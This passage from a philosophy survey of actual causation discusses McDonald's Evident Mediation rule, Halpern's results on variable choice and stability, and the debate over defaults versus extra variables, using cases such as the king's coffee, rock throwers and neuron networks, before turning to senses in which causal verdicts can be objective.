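Stability seems to offer a reason, because adding N reverses the smaller model's result. However, we could always add more variables, so it is hard to show that any model is stable. And if two models give different results, we need a reason to trust the larger one.

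### McDonald's repair

McDonald published a more precise rule in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2025. It relies on a distinction between two ways a variable can come between two others. W mediates between X and Z if X appears in the equation for W and W appears in the equation for Z.

- W fully mediates if it replaces X in the equation for Z.
- W partially mediates if X and W both appear in the equation for Z.

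Suppose Suzy is the only person throwing. The equation Z = X links her throw to the shattering. If we add a variable W for whether her rock hits the window, the equations become W = X and Z = W. Changing X while holding W fixed makes no difference to Z, so W fully mediates. In the king's coffee example, the equation is Z = max(X, N). If we hold N at 0, the king's survival still depends on whether the assassin adds poison, so N partially mediates the effect of her choice.

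McDonald calls the rule Evident Mediation. An apt model must include every event that, if added, would partially mediate between two of its variables without making the model inaccurate. The three-variable model of the king's coffee breaks this rule because it leaves out N.

The rule is needed because of how recipes such as the route test work. The king would have survived whatever the assassin did, because the antidote would have saved him from the poison. His survival depends on her choice only if we hold fixed that no neutralisation takes place, and whether neutralisation takes place itself depends on her choice. McDonald calls this de facto dependence, and calls the event we hold fixed the anchoring event. Route tests find causes in preemption cases by detecting this kind of dependence. They can hold an event fixed only if the model contains it, so they can give the wrong answer when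 the model leaves out the anchoring event.

The rule is useful in cases other than the king's coffee. In the story of the backup poisoner, if a model has variables only for the assassin's poisoning and the death, the poisoning is not identified as a cause, because the victim dies either way. The backup's action would partially mediate between the two, so Evident Mediation requires us to add a variable for it, and the route test then identifies the assassin's poisoning as a cause. In late preemption, the rule also requires a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. Theorists were already adding these variables, and McDonald explains why they should.

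### Are full mediators harmless?

McDonald holds that we can safely leave out full mediators. A full mediator only passes on the influence of an earlier variable, so each value of that variable already implies a value for the mediator. For example, Suzy's rock hits if and only if she throws it. Some such omissions are unavoidable, because a model is finite and there may be infinitely many events between a throw and a shattering. We already left one out when we dropped S from the model of late preemption, and this didn't change any verdict.

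But Hitchcock's hiker example shows that full mediators can matter. The boulder's fall counted as a cause of the hiker's survival only when we added a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. This variable replaces the fall in the equation for survival, since a boulder kills by reaching someone who has not ducked. It fully mediates between the fall and the survival by McDonald's definition.

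Evident Mediation permits models with and without this variable, and one apt model is enough for the fall to count as a cause. Hitchcock's rule that models should include only serious possibilities would exclude the larger model, since it has a boulder hanging in mid-air. But McDonald suspects that an apt model needs only accuracy and Evident Mediation, and this solution requires Hitchcock's rule as well. Gallow's complaint that the verdicts of many theories change when we remove an inessential link seems to apply here.

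### Which events may we add?

Evident Mediation also needs a limit on what counts as an event. Let M = 1 if the coffee is safe and contains no antidote, so M = min(X, 1 − Y). The king survives if the coffee contains the antidote or is safe without it, so Z = max(Y, M). These equations give the right outcome in all four cases, and M partially mediates between the antidote and the king's survival.

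The actual value of M is 0 because the coffee contains antidote. Suppose we hold M at 0 and take the antidote away. Without antidote, M can be 0 only if the coffee is unsafe, so the king dies. This makes the antidote a cause of his survival again.

One reply is that M breaks the rule about distinct events, since whether the coffee contains no antidote is hardly independent of whether the bodyguard adds any. But N has the same problem, because an antidote cannot neutralise poison that isn't there. If we allow N because the poison might have come from someone other than the assassin, we should also allow M because the antidote might have evaporated before the king drank the coffee.

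It seems more promising to say that neutralisation is a real process, while M merely joins two separate facts. This is plausible, but it goes beyond McDonald's account of events, which treats an event as roughly an object having a property during some period. Coffee can have the property of being safe and free of antidote, so to exclude M she would have to say which properties are eligible. McDonald acknowledges the wider issue in her survey, concluding that the remaining work on aptness is closely connected to questions about possibility, what exists, and parts and wholes.

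### Could a finite model comply?

Even if we settle which events are eligible, Evident Mediation might seem impossible to satisfy. A player strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight-ball into a pocket. The eight-ball would not have gone in if something had blocked the cue ball, or if the cue ball had exploded or dissolved. Such possibilities are endless, so if the absence of each one were a partial mediator, no finite model would be apt.

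McDonald replies that these absences do not mediate. There is nothing on the table to block the cue ball, so nothing blocks it whether or not the player strikes it. The strike therefore does not appear in the equation for blocking, and the model can leave blocking out. But a model that already has a variable for whether there is an obstacle on the table would have to include blocking, because with an obstacle there, blocking would depend on the strike and so be a partial mediator.

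By the same reasoning, we do not need N if the bodyguard adds no antidote and we model only the assassin's choice and the king's survival. Neutralisation cannot happen in that model, whatever the assassin does. We need N once we add a variable for the bodyguard's choice, because the model then covers cases in which the cup contains antidote.

In a harder version of the objection, Suzy's rock stays on course only because the gravity of Billy's rock pulls on it slightly throughout its flight. If time is infinitely divisible, no finite model could represent every moment of this influence. McDonald answers that capturing the influence would require adding at least two variables at once, such as one for the position of each rock, and Evident Mediation considers only one new variable at a time.

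This makes the rule possible to satisfy, but it fits poorly with the reason for the rule. If recipes go wrong when a model leaves out an anchoring event, it should not matter whether representing the dependence takes one extra variable or two. McDonald does not show that structure requiring two new variables never affects a verdict.

To tell whether a model already includes every partial mediator, McDonald suggests looking for an obvious omission and checking whether the model gives the verdicts we expect. She concedes that this is not ideal, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can claim that the model left something out, but she argues that the objector then has to produce the missing variable. This constrains objectors, since other people can examine the proposed event and test its equation. However, an event can pass those tests and still give the wrong verdict, as M does.

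## Test cases for the two solutions

Defaults and extra variables can each explain why the antidote did not save the king. To choose between them, we need cases where their answers differ. A story about a dog and a partition favours extra variables, while the staged rescue favours defaults.

### The dog and the partition

In Nappo's story, Suzy and Billy are passing a ball to each other in a field, as they do every Sunday. Engineers have built a transparent partition between them without their knowledge, and today it is up. Suzy throws the ball, but Billy's dog leaps and catches it just before it would hit the partition. It is a little unclear whether the dog kept the ball from Billy, since the partition would have stopped it anyway, but it is much clearer that the partition did not.

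- D = 1 if the dog catches the ball, 0 if not
- R = 1 if the partition is raised, 0 if it is down
- Z = 1 if the ball fails to reach Billy, 0 if it reaches him

The equation is Z = max(D, R) and every variable is actually 1, as with the two rock throwers.

A normality ranking does not separate the two stories. The witness for the partition has no catch and no partition. Like the rock throwers' witness, it removes two unusual things and adds none, so it is more normal than what happened, and the partition counts as a cause. We could avoid this by ranking a lowered partition as very abnormal, but an invisible barrier in a field on a Sunday is plainly more unusual than its absence. That ranking would also stop the dog's catch from counting as a cause, because the catch has the same witness.

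Now let H = 1 if the ball hits the partition.

- H = min(R, 1 − D)
- Z = max(D, H)

Nappo tries this and concludes that nothing changes. (Nappo also adds a variable for whether the ball is in the dog's mouth, which always equals D and does not affect the answer.) Nappo reasons that AC2(b) holds because, when the partition is up, the ball fails to reach Billy whatever the dog does. But AC2(b) also requires the outcome to stay the same when we return any of the variables between cause and effect to their actual values. The ball never actually hit the partition, so we also have to check what happens when H is 0.

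| Setting | D | R | H | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Witness: no catch, partition down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the partition again | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also return H to its actual value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the ball reaches Billy, so AC2(b) fails. Nappo includes this requirement when stating the definition, but the calculation stops at the third row. No other witness works either, because the partition affects Z only through H, and raising or lowering it makes no difference to Z when H is held fixed. The partition is therefore not a cause, while the dog's catch still is.

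So Nappo is right that a ranking alone gives the wrong answer here, but wrong that the extra variable doesn't help. A theory with a normality ranking still needs well-chosen variables, and in this case, once we have them, we don't need the ranking. This does not refute defaults, since a theory can use both.

### When the antidote brings the poison

In the staged rescue, the friend adds poison only because the assistant has already added an antidote. McDonald discusses a variant called "bogus antidote", in which a bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the king's coffee. An assassin who is obliged to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him sees this and realises she can now use her poison safely.

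A, P and S again stand for antidote, poison and survival, and we add N = 1 if the antidote neutralises the poison.

- P = A
- N = min(A, P)
- S = max(N, 1 − P)

In the actual case, all four variables are 1. To test the route from A through N to S, we hold P at 1 and change A to 0. Then N and S are both 0 and the king dies, so the antidote still counts as a cause of his survival.

McDonald agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer that once N is added, the model no longer matches the one for the backup poisoner story, but she grants that the verdict stays the same. By her account, they think N at least explains why the verdict sounds wrong. With N in the model, we can represent the antidote failing to work, in which case adding the antidote would have led to the king's death. Blanchard and Schaffer suggest that the remaining fault may lie in the recipe, which someone could amend now that the two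 stories have different models. That is a reasonable hope, but the case is still unsolved.

McDonald prefers to accept the verdict. The equations are true only if the bodyguard spilled enough of the right antidote to neutralise whatever the assassin added, and calling that a cause of survival does not sound so wrong. She also takes up Blanchard and Schaffer's suggestion about responsibility. We normally credit people with saving a life, but this bodyguard also brought about the danger, so we withhold the credit and may mistake this for a judgment about causation.

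We can test the suggestion on the seven-neuron short-circuit network, where nobody deserves credit or blame. In this network, C starts a signal through F that would stop E from firing, but C also blocks that signal through B. Let N = 1 if B blocks F's signal to G.

- N = min(F, B)
- G = min(F, 1 − N)

The other equations stay the same, with A firing and D silent throughout.

| Setting | C | B | F | N | G | E |
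|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silence C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Silence C but hold F at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the route from C through B, N and G to E is active, so C still counts as a cause of E's firing. That still seems wrong, and responsibility can't explain why. C is not a cause on Hall's and Gallow's theories, which use defaults. McDonald concedes that theories like these keep an advantage for anyone who is sure that the antidote was not a cause. How much this advantage matters depends on how sure we are, and many people have no clear view about the staged rescue.

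### One formula, two mechanisms

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that extra variables help in many more cases. One comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A bulb lights if a switch points left and there is a battery at A, or if the switch points right and there is a battery at B. Both batteries are in place, and the switch points right. The battery at A seems irrelevant, but the 2005 definition counts it as a cause because the bulb would depend on it if the switch pointed left. Halpern thinks normality doesn't help here, since all the settings seem equally normal.

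S = 1 means that the switch points right, and L = 1 means that the bulb is lit. The equation is L = max(min(A, 1 − S), min(B, S)). A second device could have exactly the same equation but use B as the switch. When B is 1, the bulb lights if A or S is 1. When B is 0, it lights only if A is 1 and S is 0. In this device, however, it seems reasonable to call A = 1 a cause, because it is one of the two things that can light the bulb when B is 1.

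Halpern separates the devices by adding variables for the ways each device can light the bulb. In the first device, the variables represent a connection from A and a connection from B. The connection from A is not actually in use, so restoring that fact defeats the witness for the battery at A, just as restoring H did for the partition. In the second device, A = 1 helps activate the mechanism that actually lights the bulb, so it remains a cause.

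The same method works for a strange voting rule from Clark Glymour and colleagues. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay at the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first person, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. Suppose the first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. In the simple model, the three votes for staying count as causes of going. They no longer count as causes when Halpern adds a variable for what each part of the rule decides.

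Extra variables can even replace the change that Halpern and Pearl made to AC2(b) to handle the example of the prisoner and the two guns. Halpern shows that the 2001 definition also gives the right answer there if we add a variable for whether B fires a gun that A has loaded. He proves more generally that whenever the 2001 definition accepts a single-variable cause that the 2005 definition rejects, we can add variables so that the 2001 definition rejects it too, without changing how the original variables depend on one another. The added variables may be unnatural, though.

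Halpern nevertheless rejects Blanchard and Schaffer's conclusion that we can do without normality. He has no matching proof that extra variables can always replace normality, and he thinks some cases need it. In an example from Jonathan Livengood, Jack and Jill both stay at home on election day in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and the Republican wins. Jack normally votes Republican and Jill normally votes Democrat. The simple model counts both abstentions as causes of the victory, because either could have mattered if enough Republicans had switched sides. Halpern says normality distinguishes the two abstentions, since voting Democrat would be abnormal for Jack but not for Jill.

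This example is less convincing than it looks, because Jill's vote would matter only if many Republicans also voted Democrat, which is highly abnormal in such a district. If we count this abnormality too, Jill's witness fails along with Jack's. A strict normality test gives Halpern's answer only if we ignore how the other voters normally behave, though normality may still make Jill's abstention the better cause of the two.

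### Is a blocked signal an event?

Adding variables distinguishes two isomorphic stories only if we can add a variable to one without adding its counterpart to the other, so we need a reason to treat the two variables differently. Neither McDonald nor Halpern makes the argument in the rest of this subsection, but it is relevant to the work of both.

In the short-circuit network, N means that B blocks F's signal. To turn this network into the backup network, we swap firing and not firing for D, F and G. N = min(F, B) then becomes N = min(1 − F, B), so N means that B fires and F does not. The equation for G becomes G = max(F, N), which is accurate for the backup network. If we add N to both networks, they are isomorphic again. McDonald's rule about partial mediators is no reason to add N to only one network, because N partially mediates between F and G in both.

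C counts as a cause in both networks, whether or not we treat a blocked signal as a real event and "B fires and F does not" as merely two facts joined together. But the distinction matters a great deal in stories with the equation Z = max(X, Y), where adding N = min(1 − X, Y) always stops Y = 1 from being a cause.

Another such story, which Andreas and Günther cite, comes from Jonathan Schaffer. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. Orders from the higher rank take priority, so the major's order, not the sergeant's, seems to be the cause. The table compares this story with four earlier ones.

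| Story | What N = 1 means | Does Y = 1 seem to be a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| King's coffee | the antidote neutralises poison | no |
| Dog and partition | the ball hits the partition | no |
| Late preemption | Billy's rock hits the window | no |
| Major and sergeant | the corporal acts on the sergeant's order | no |
| Simultaneous throws | Billy is the only one who throws | yes |

Adding N gives the right answer in the first four stories and the wrong one in the fifth. Someone who solves the problem with extra variables has to explain why we may add N only in the first four.

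Halpern offers a possible reason that doesn't mention defaults. He says adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it, so we must not simply define it in terms of other variables. If Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, nobody can make it false that Billy is the only one who throws. Neutralisation is different, because an antidote might fail even when there is poison in the cup.

But we can get around it by changing the description. Let N = 1 if Billy's rock breaks the window unaided. This happens exactly when he throws and Suzy doesn't, and we could prevent it even then by strengthening the glass. In the backup network, a similar variable could represent whether B makes G fire without help from F, which we could prevent by damaging a connection. Halpern can hardly object that these variables are artificial, since he admits that the variables he adds to Spohn's circuit correspond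 to no physical part. He keeps them because they describe how a modeller thinks the bulb comes to be lit.

A stricter rule would allow N only if it stands for a process described by what takes part in it, not by what is missing. This would allow poison reacting with an antidote and a ball striking a partition. It would exclude breaking a window unaided, which partly consists in Suzy's rock being absent. The corporal is a borderline case, since acting on the sergeant's order may just mean hearing it while the major is silent.

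This rule seems to draw the line in the right place, but to apply it we have to know what counts as something missing. In the neuron networks, we treat firing as a signal and silence as the lack of one. Suppose instead that F hums constantly and signals by going quiet. Then "B fires and F does not" would describe two signals meeting at G, and would look as real as a block. So we have to know F's inactive state, which is what Hall means by a default.

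The charge that variable choice reintroduces defaults is therefore partly right. But choosing variables seems to require only a distinction between active and inert states, not facts about frequency or morality. A chemist can find out whether two substances react without knowing how often bodyguards use antidotes or whether they should. The distinction between active and inert states would give us little guidance in Hall's cellular automaton, where no colour is inert.

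### Verdicts that keep changing

If adding one variable can change a verdict, adding another might change it back, which would make Blanchard and Schaffer's stability rule hard to satisfy. Halpern proves that under the 2005 definition, without normality, the verdict can keep changing indefinitely as variables are added.

His proof concerns conservative extensions, which add detail to a model without contradicting anything in it. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it keeps the same background conditions and all the old variables, and if each old variable still responds in the same way whenever we set the others.

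Halpern's proof uses abstract variables, but we can illustrate its pattern with a series of potential assassins. None of them adds poison, and the bodyguard's antidote works against all their poisons. We start with a model containing only the antidote and the king's survival, then add one variable at a time.

| Variable added | Is the antidote a cause of survival? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| whether the first assassin leaves out poison | yes |
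| whether the antidote neutralises the first assassin's poison | no |
| whether the second assassin leaves out poison | yes |
| whether the antidote neutralises the second assassin's poison | no |

Each new assassin provides a witness in which the king's life depends on the antidote, and each neutralisation variable removes that witness. We can keep adding assassins and neutralisation variables in turn for as long as we like.

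Halpern finds this "disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. If a new variable made a difference in ordinary circumstances, we would probably have noticed it already. He makes this precise with a theorem about models that include a normality ordering. Suppose that X = x is not a cause of φ in the smaller model, and that two further conditions hold:

- The larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one. If we set only old variables, the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual world in one model exactly when it is in the other.
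- The larger model respects the equations for the new variables. This means that if a new variable departs from the value that its equation and the actual background conditions give it, the resulting world is not at least as normal as the actual one.

Then X = x is not a cause of φ in the larger model either, unless some smaller part of X = x was already a cause in the smaller model. A single variable has no smaller part, so one that is not a cause in the smaller model cannot become a cause in the larger model.

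Joint causes are less stable. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote, and the candidate wins if the vote, the first scanner's record or the combined output of both scanners is positive. The first scanner's record is a cause by itself, so by AC3 the two records together are not. If a variable is added to the model, the first record is no longer a cause by itself, and the two records become a joint cause. If a second variable is added, they are no longer a joint cause. Halpern proves that, under the same conditions, a joint cause that stops being one as variables are added never becomes one again.

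This solution relies mainly on the condition about new variables, which Halpern calls "clearly quite a strong one". The condition is reasonable in the assassin example. There is normally no second assassin, so a world in which one poisons the coffee is less normal than the actual world and cannot serve as a witness.

Imposing Halpern's condition would be wrong for the rock throwers. If a model contains only Suzy's throw and the window, with Billy's throw left in the background, the window shatters whatever Suzy does, so her throw is not a cause. Adding a variable for Billy's throw corrects this mistake. Suzy's throw becomes a cause because the window would depend on it if Billy had not thrown. Under Halpern's condition, a world without Billy's throw could not be a witness, and the mistake would remain. The theorem therefore guarantees a stable verdict only when everything the smaller model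 left out was normal, and it does not establish whether the verdict was right to begin with.

### Boulders and switches

Andreas and Günther test normality on the example of a hiker who ducks a falling boulder. Without normality, the 2005 and 2015 definitions count the boulder's fall as a cause of the hiker's survival because they allow a witness in which the boulder rolls toward the hiker without having fallen. Halpern treats worlds that break the equations as less normal, which rules out this witness.

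But the wrong verdict returns if we add a variable for a second boulder that could have fallen but did not. In the new witness, the second boulder falls instead of the first. Under his equation, the hiker ducks only for the first boulder, so the second one hits him. This world satisfies every equation, and it seems as normal as the actual world because one boulder falls in each. The first boulder's fall is now a cause of survival under the 2005 definition with normality, and part of a cause under the 2015 revision. Adding only an absence to the model has changed the verdict, and Halpern's theorem does not prevent this because a world in which the second boulder falls is no less normal than the actual one.

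Ruling out worlds that break the equations also causes trouble for late preemption. Under the 2015 revision, Suzy's throw is a cause because the window would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still missed. That world breaks an equation, since Billy's rock would have hit the window. In the backup poisoner story, Halpern and Hitchcock could use the norm against poisoning to keep a similar witness, but there is no norm that an accurate rock should miss its target. Without this witness, the two throws jointly become the cause of the shattering, so Billy's late throw counts as part of the cause. The 2005 definition avoids this result because it can use the world in which neither child throws, which breaks no equation.

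Normality handles switches better. In one example, flipping a lever sends a train down the right track instead of the left, and the train arrives either way. If each track has its own variable, route tests and both Halpern–Pearl definitions wrongly count the flip as a cause of the arrival. The witness has the lever unflipped and the left track still empty, which violates the equation for the left track, so a normality ordering can exclude it.

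Gallow's theory, in which causes must be deviant, has more difficulty. If flipping the lever is deviant, the theory counts it as a cause of the train's arrival. If neither position is more deviant than the other, the lever's position cannot cause anything, including the train's taking the right track. Andreas and Günther also describe Paula, who usually drives through a tunnel to cross a mountain range. One day the tunnel is closed, so she takes the mountain pass. The closure caused her to take the pass, but it does not seem to have caused her to cross the mountains. Gallow's theory counts it as a cause of both, because the closure is deviant.

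Andreas and Günther still accept that normality helps to decide which omissions are causes. Their own "epochetic" theory relies on suspending judgment instead of on counterfactuals, and they report that it gives the right verdicts on switches, including Paula's tunnel. They also suggest how Gallow could use the same idea to make defaults depend on the situation. We suspend judgment about whether the cause and the effect occurred, keep our other relevant beliefs, and take the outcome we would then expect as the default.

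This suggestion works well for the king's coffee. If we know the coffee isn't poisoned, we expect the king to live whether or not we know about the antidote, so his survival is a default and needs no cause. If we know it is poisoned and have no reason to expect an antidote, we expect him to die, so his survival is deviant and the antidote can cause it. In the staged rescue, the answer depends on whether we also suspend judgment about the poison. If we still believe the coffee is poisoned, we expect the victim to die, and the antidote can count as a cause. If we set that belief aside because the poison depended on the antidote, we expect him to live, and the antidote cannot count as a cause.

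## What kind of objectivity is at stake

Andreas and Günther's suggestion makes the verdict on the staged rescue depend on which beliefs we set aside. Some philosophers would reject it for that reason alone, because they think what caused what is an objective matter. Much of the opposition to normality rankings comes from the same view. But "objective" has several senses, and a theory may be objective in one but not another.

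### Three senses of "objective"

- Independence: what caused what does not depend on anyone's norms or interests.
- Invariance: every accurate description of a situation gives the same verdict.
- Determinacy: a causal claim is definitely true or false once we have stated whatever else it depends on, such as a set of variables or a ranking.

Suppose we use the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition with a normality ranking to decide whether the antidote caused the king to survive.

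| Variables in the model | Ranking | Is the antidote a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| poison, antidote, survival | each substance adds 1 | yes |
| poison, antidote, survival | poison adds 2, antidote adds 1 | no |
| poison, antidote, neutralisation, survival | each substance adds 1 | no |

The claim is determinate, because the stated variables and ranking give a definite answer. It is not independent, since a harsher view of poisoning can change that answer. It is not invariant either, since adding neutralisation to the model changes the answer even though both models are accurate.

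We ask only for determinacy in the case of velocity, though it may seem too little to ask for. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is the passenger's real speed. This relativity is harmless because nobody's preferences affect the speed relative to a given frame, and anyone who knows how the frames move can convert one figure into the other. Some of the relativity in theories of causation may be equally harmless.

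In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald uses "realism" for the view that questions about causation have answers independent of minds and language, and "objectivity" for the view that these questions have determinate answers without further qualification. An anti-realist about actual causation thinks that what caused what depends partly on us. This view is compatible with realism about structural equations, and several philosophers hold both.

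### Inert states and starting times

Hall's inert states are good candidates for independence, because what a neuron does when unstimulated does not depend on what anyone thinks it should do. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock mention other defaults that involve no norms. Moore holds that only events, meaning changes in a system's state, can be causes, so on his view a lightning strike can cause a fire but the presence of oxygen cannot. Glymour and colleagues suggest that causal judgments depend on a system's starting conditions. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent such ideas by treating the state at some starting time as the default and later changes as atypical.

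Someone still has to choose the starting time, and the choice can change which events count as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks together, and we apply the partial ordering of worlds. If we start before the throws, the world in which neither child throws is more normal than the actual one, so each throw is a cause of the shattering. If we start when both rocks are in the air, their flight is the default. A world without rocks in flight is less normal than the actual one, so neither rock's flight counts as a cause.

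This looks like the harmless kind of relativity. We can say which starting time we mean, and anyone who knows the equations can work out the verdict for a different one. Hall's inert states may also be relative to a level of description, since being alive is a default in everyday thinking but perhaps not in physiology. McDonald lists Hall among those willing to give up realism about actual causation. But this relativity need not threaten independence, as long as the system's behaviour determines the inert state once we have chosen the level.

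### Objective equations, subjective causes

Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that norms would make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. People disagree about morality, institutions invent policies, and which of several conflicting norms applies depends on the conversation. They accept that their account of actual causation has all these features, but reply in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". They think we should look for it in the equations, which describe what would happen under interventions. Actual causation is a more specialised notion that we use to assign responsibility after the event. We confuse it with the causal relations in the equations partly because English uses the verb "cause" for both.

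Halpern and Hitchcock had already argued that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective even without norms, because the choice of variables is partly subjective. They contrast this with the usual view that a philosopher analyses causation the way a chemist analyses a molecule. Their example is a traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All four answers seem reasonable, and a modeller can get each one by choosing suitable variables.

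This example supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. The four experts need not disagree, because the accident could have depended on all four factors. Their interests explain which true claim each makes, but don't make any of the claims true. *How Do Causes Depend on Us* calls a similar kind of dependence pragmatic, meaning that physical facts settle whether a belief is true, and facts about us explain why we care about those physical facts rather than others. It distinguishes this from cases where the context supplies a hidden parameter that affects whether the belief is true. Norms work in this second way in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, so a neighbour's promise to water the flowers can make it true that her failure to water them caused their death.

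Even this relativity resembles that of velocity in one respect. Two people who agree on the equations but rank worlds differently can each work out what the other should say about the flowers. The relativity becomes a problem when someone uses the causal claim to justify blame. Suppose we blame the neighbour because her omission killed the flowers, and the omission counts as a cause only because she should have watered them. We then count her broken promise twice, once as a wrong and once as part of the evidence that the wrong did damage. A court that treats causation and wrongdoing as separate questions would have reason to object.

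Hitchcock's own position leaves more room for realism than this might suggest. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) distinguish the causal structure of a preemption case, which includes facts such as what the backup poisoner would have done, from the further judgment that the assassin caused the death. They ask what purpose the further judgment serves. Norms can affect which causes we name without affecting the structure. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) questioned the assumption that there is an objective fact about whether "the causal relation" holds between two events. He objects to the assumption of a single relation rather than to objectivity, because events can be connected in many ways.

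In the case of the king's coffee, the antidote would have saved the king if there had been poison, but it neutralised nothing. Neither fact depends on a norm. If "cause" can refer to more than one connection, people who disagree about the antidote may be using the word for different connections, all of them objective.

### Could normality itself be objective?

Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, writes that theories with normality rankings receive "incredulous stares" because normality seems partly subjective and actual causation does not. These theories' verdicts also depend on the choice of both variables and defaults. Huber proposes to interpret the rankings objectively and use them for counterfactuals as well as normality.

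The proposal builds on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which compares possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Lewis gave most weight to avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then to matching the actual facts over as large a region as possible, and then to avoiding small violations. Huber places two corresponding constraints on rankings of worlds, one relating the ranks to the equations and the other relating them to what actually happens. He shows that a single ranking that meets both constraints can replace both the equations and normality without changing any claims about laws, causes or counterfactuals.

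An objective ranking would satisfy independence, but it would still have to give plausible verdicts. The equations alone don't provide such a ranking for the king's coffee. The poison and the antidote are both exogenous in the three-variable model, so adding either one breaks no equation, and we have no reason yet to rank one as less normal than the other. Frequencies are objective enough, but ranking by them makes the antidote a cause in a court where poisonings are common and antidotes are rare. Discussing attempts of this general kind, Spohn concludes in *Causation* that if causation is relative to a model and tied to notions that are relative to a subject, we can't presuppose that it is objective, and its objectivity has to be "constructively earned".

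### The same verdict in every correct model

Gallow aims for what he calls Model Invariance. If two correct models both contain C and E, a theory should give the same verdict in both on whether C caused E. He also holds that a correct model stays correct when we remove certain inessential variables. For example, we can leave oxygen out of a model of how a match lights, as long as oxygen is present.

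Early preemption shows how demanding this is. In the full model, X and Y stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, S and B for whether their rocks hit the window, and Z for whether the window shatters. Billy actually throws, so we can remove Y and write B = 1 − X. B then only passes on the influence of Suzy's throw, so we can remove B too.

| Variables | Equations | Suzy's throw a cause on Hitchcock's route test? | On Gallow's theory? |
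|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, S, B, Z | S = X; B = min(Y, 1 − X); Z = max(S, B) | yes | yes |
| X, S, B, Z | S = X; B = 1 − X; Z = max(S, B) | yes | yes |
| X, S, Z | S = X; Z = max(S, 1 − X) | no | yes |

The smallest model still describes the case accurately, since the window shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, or if she doesn't throw and Billy breaks it instead. But the route test relied on holding B at 0, which is no longer possible. If X is 0, Z is 1 whatever the value of S. Both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition fail here for the same reason. Gallow's theory requires only that Z depend on S in the equation for Z while X keeps its actual value, and it does.

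We could also stop a verdict from varying with the model by saying that C caused E if at least one correct model gives that result, or only if all of them do. Gallow points out that the first policy makes it hard to show that something was not a cause, because we would have to check every correct model, and the second makes it equally hard to show that something was. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good*, Woodward's 2003 definition of a cause was relative to the set of variables under study, but in 2008 he removed this restriction from his most general notion of a cause. The paper defends the restriction.

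Gallow's invariance does not extend to every accurate model. The model Z = max(X, Y) is accurate for early preemption, just as it is for late preemption. But it treats the two throws exactly alike, including their default values, so no theory could use it to conclude that only Suzy's throw was a cause. Gallow has to say that this model is incorrect, because it represents the throws as affecting the window along separate paths. A theory that gives the ordinary verdict about preemption can therefore be invariant only across models that include enough structure, and we still need to know what structure is essential. Gallow's verdicts also depend on which states are defaults, so their independence depends on where those defaults come from.

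### Relativity without defaults

McDonald argues that some relativity would remain even if we gave up defaults to protect objectivity. Whether a model is accurate and follows the rules for choosing variables depends on which background facts we hold fixed. McDonald calls the range of possibilities those facts leave open a "modal profile".

In one of her examples, Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives at a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Let X = 1 if the chip is red and Y = 1 if Alice pecks, and let the equation be Y = X. The equation implies that if the chip were red, Alice would peck. This is true if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because any red chip would be scarlet, but false if the chip could have been any physically possible colour, because Alice would ignore a crimson one.

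The number of variables can also depend on the modal profile. The lever and the two tracks needed one variable or two, depending on whether there could have been a second train. As McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, this difficulty affects any theory that explains actual causation in terms of counterfactuals or general causal dependence, whether or not it uses causal models.

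Some modal profiles lead to strange verdicts. In a case McDonald adapts from Carolina Sartorio, the Queen of England asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The plant is in a greenhouse that is open only from 12:00 to 12:15, and the biscuits are available only at that time, at least twenty minutes away. If we hold these facts fixed, the prince can water the plant or eat biscuits but not both, so eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt. And if the biscuits gave him a stomachache, his failure to water the plant caused the stomachache. Neither claim seems true if he could have done both.

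### Could one model cover every possibility?

McDonald gives two replies to the objection that this relativity comes only from using small models and that a complete model of all the possibilities would remove it. The first uses a device described by Daniel Hausman, Reuben Stern and Naftali Weinberger, in which a cylinder of gas sits in a water bath at a constant temperature. A plunger at the top can be locked in one of three positions or left free to move, with a weight on it.

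| Plunger | What determines what |
|---|---|
| locked | the plunger's position determines the volume, which affects the pressure; the weight has no effect |
| free | the weight determines the pressure, which affects the volume; the volume determines the plunger's position |

Unlocking the plunger reverses the direction of some dependencies, so unlike an ordinary intervention, it changes the equations for other variables. McDonald concludes that no single model of the usual kind can cover both possibilities, so no model can cover all possibilities.

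Her second reply is that a complete representation would contain far too many causes. For example, a car was parked in a suburb of Seattle on 21 May 1932. It is physically possible, though wildly unlikely, for the car to have instead travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded in time to kill the first person with COVID-19. That would have prevented the pandemic, so in a complete representation the parked car would be a direct cause of the pandemic.

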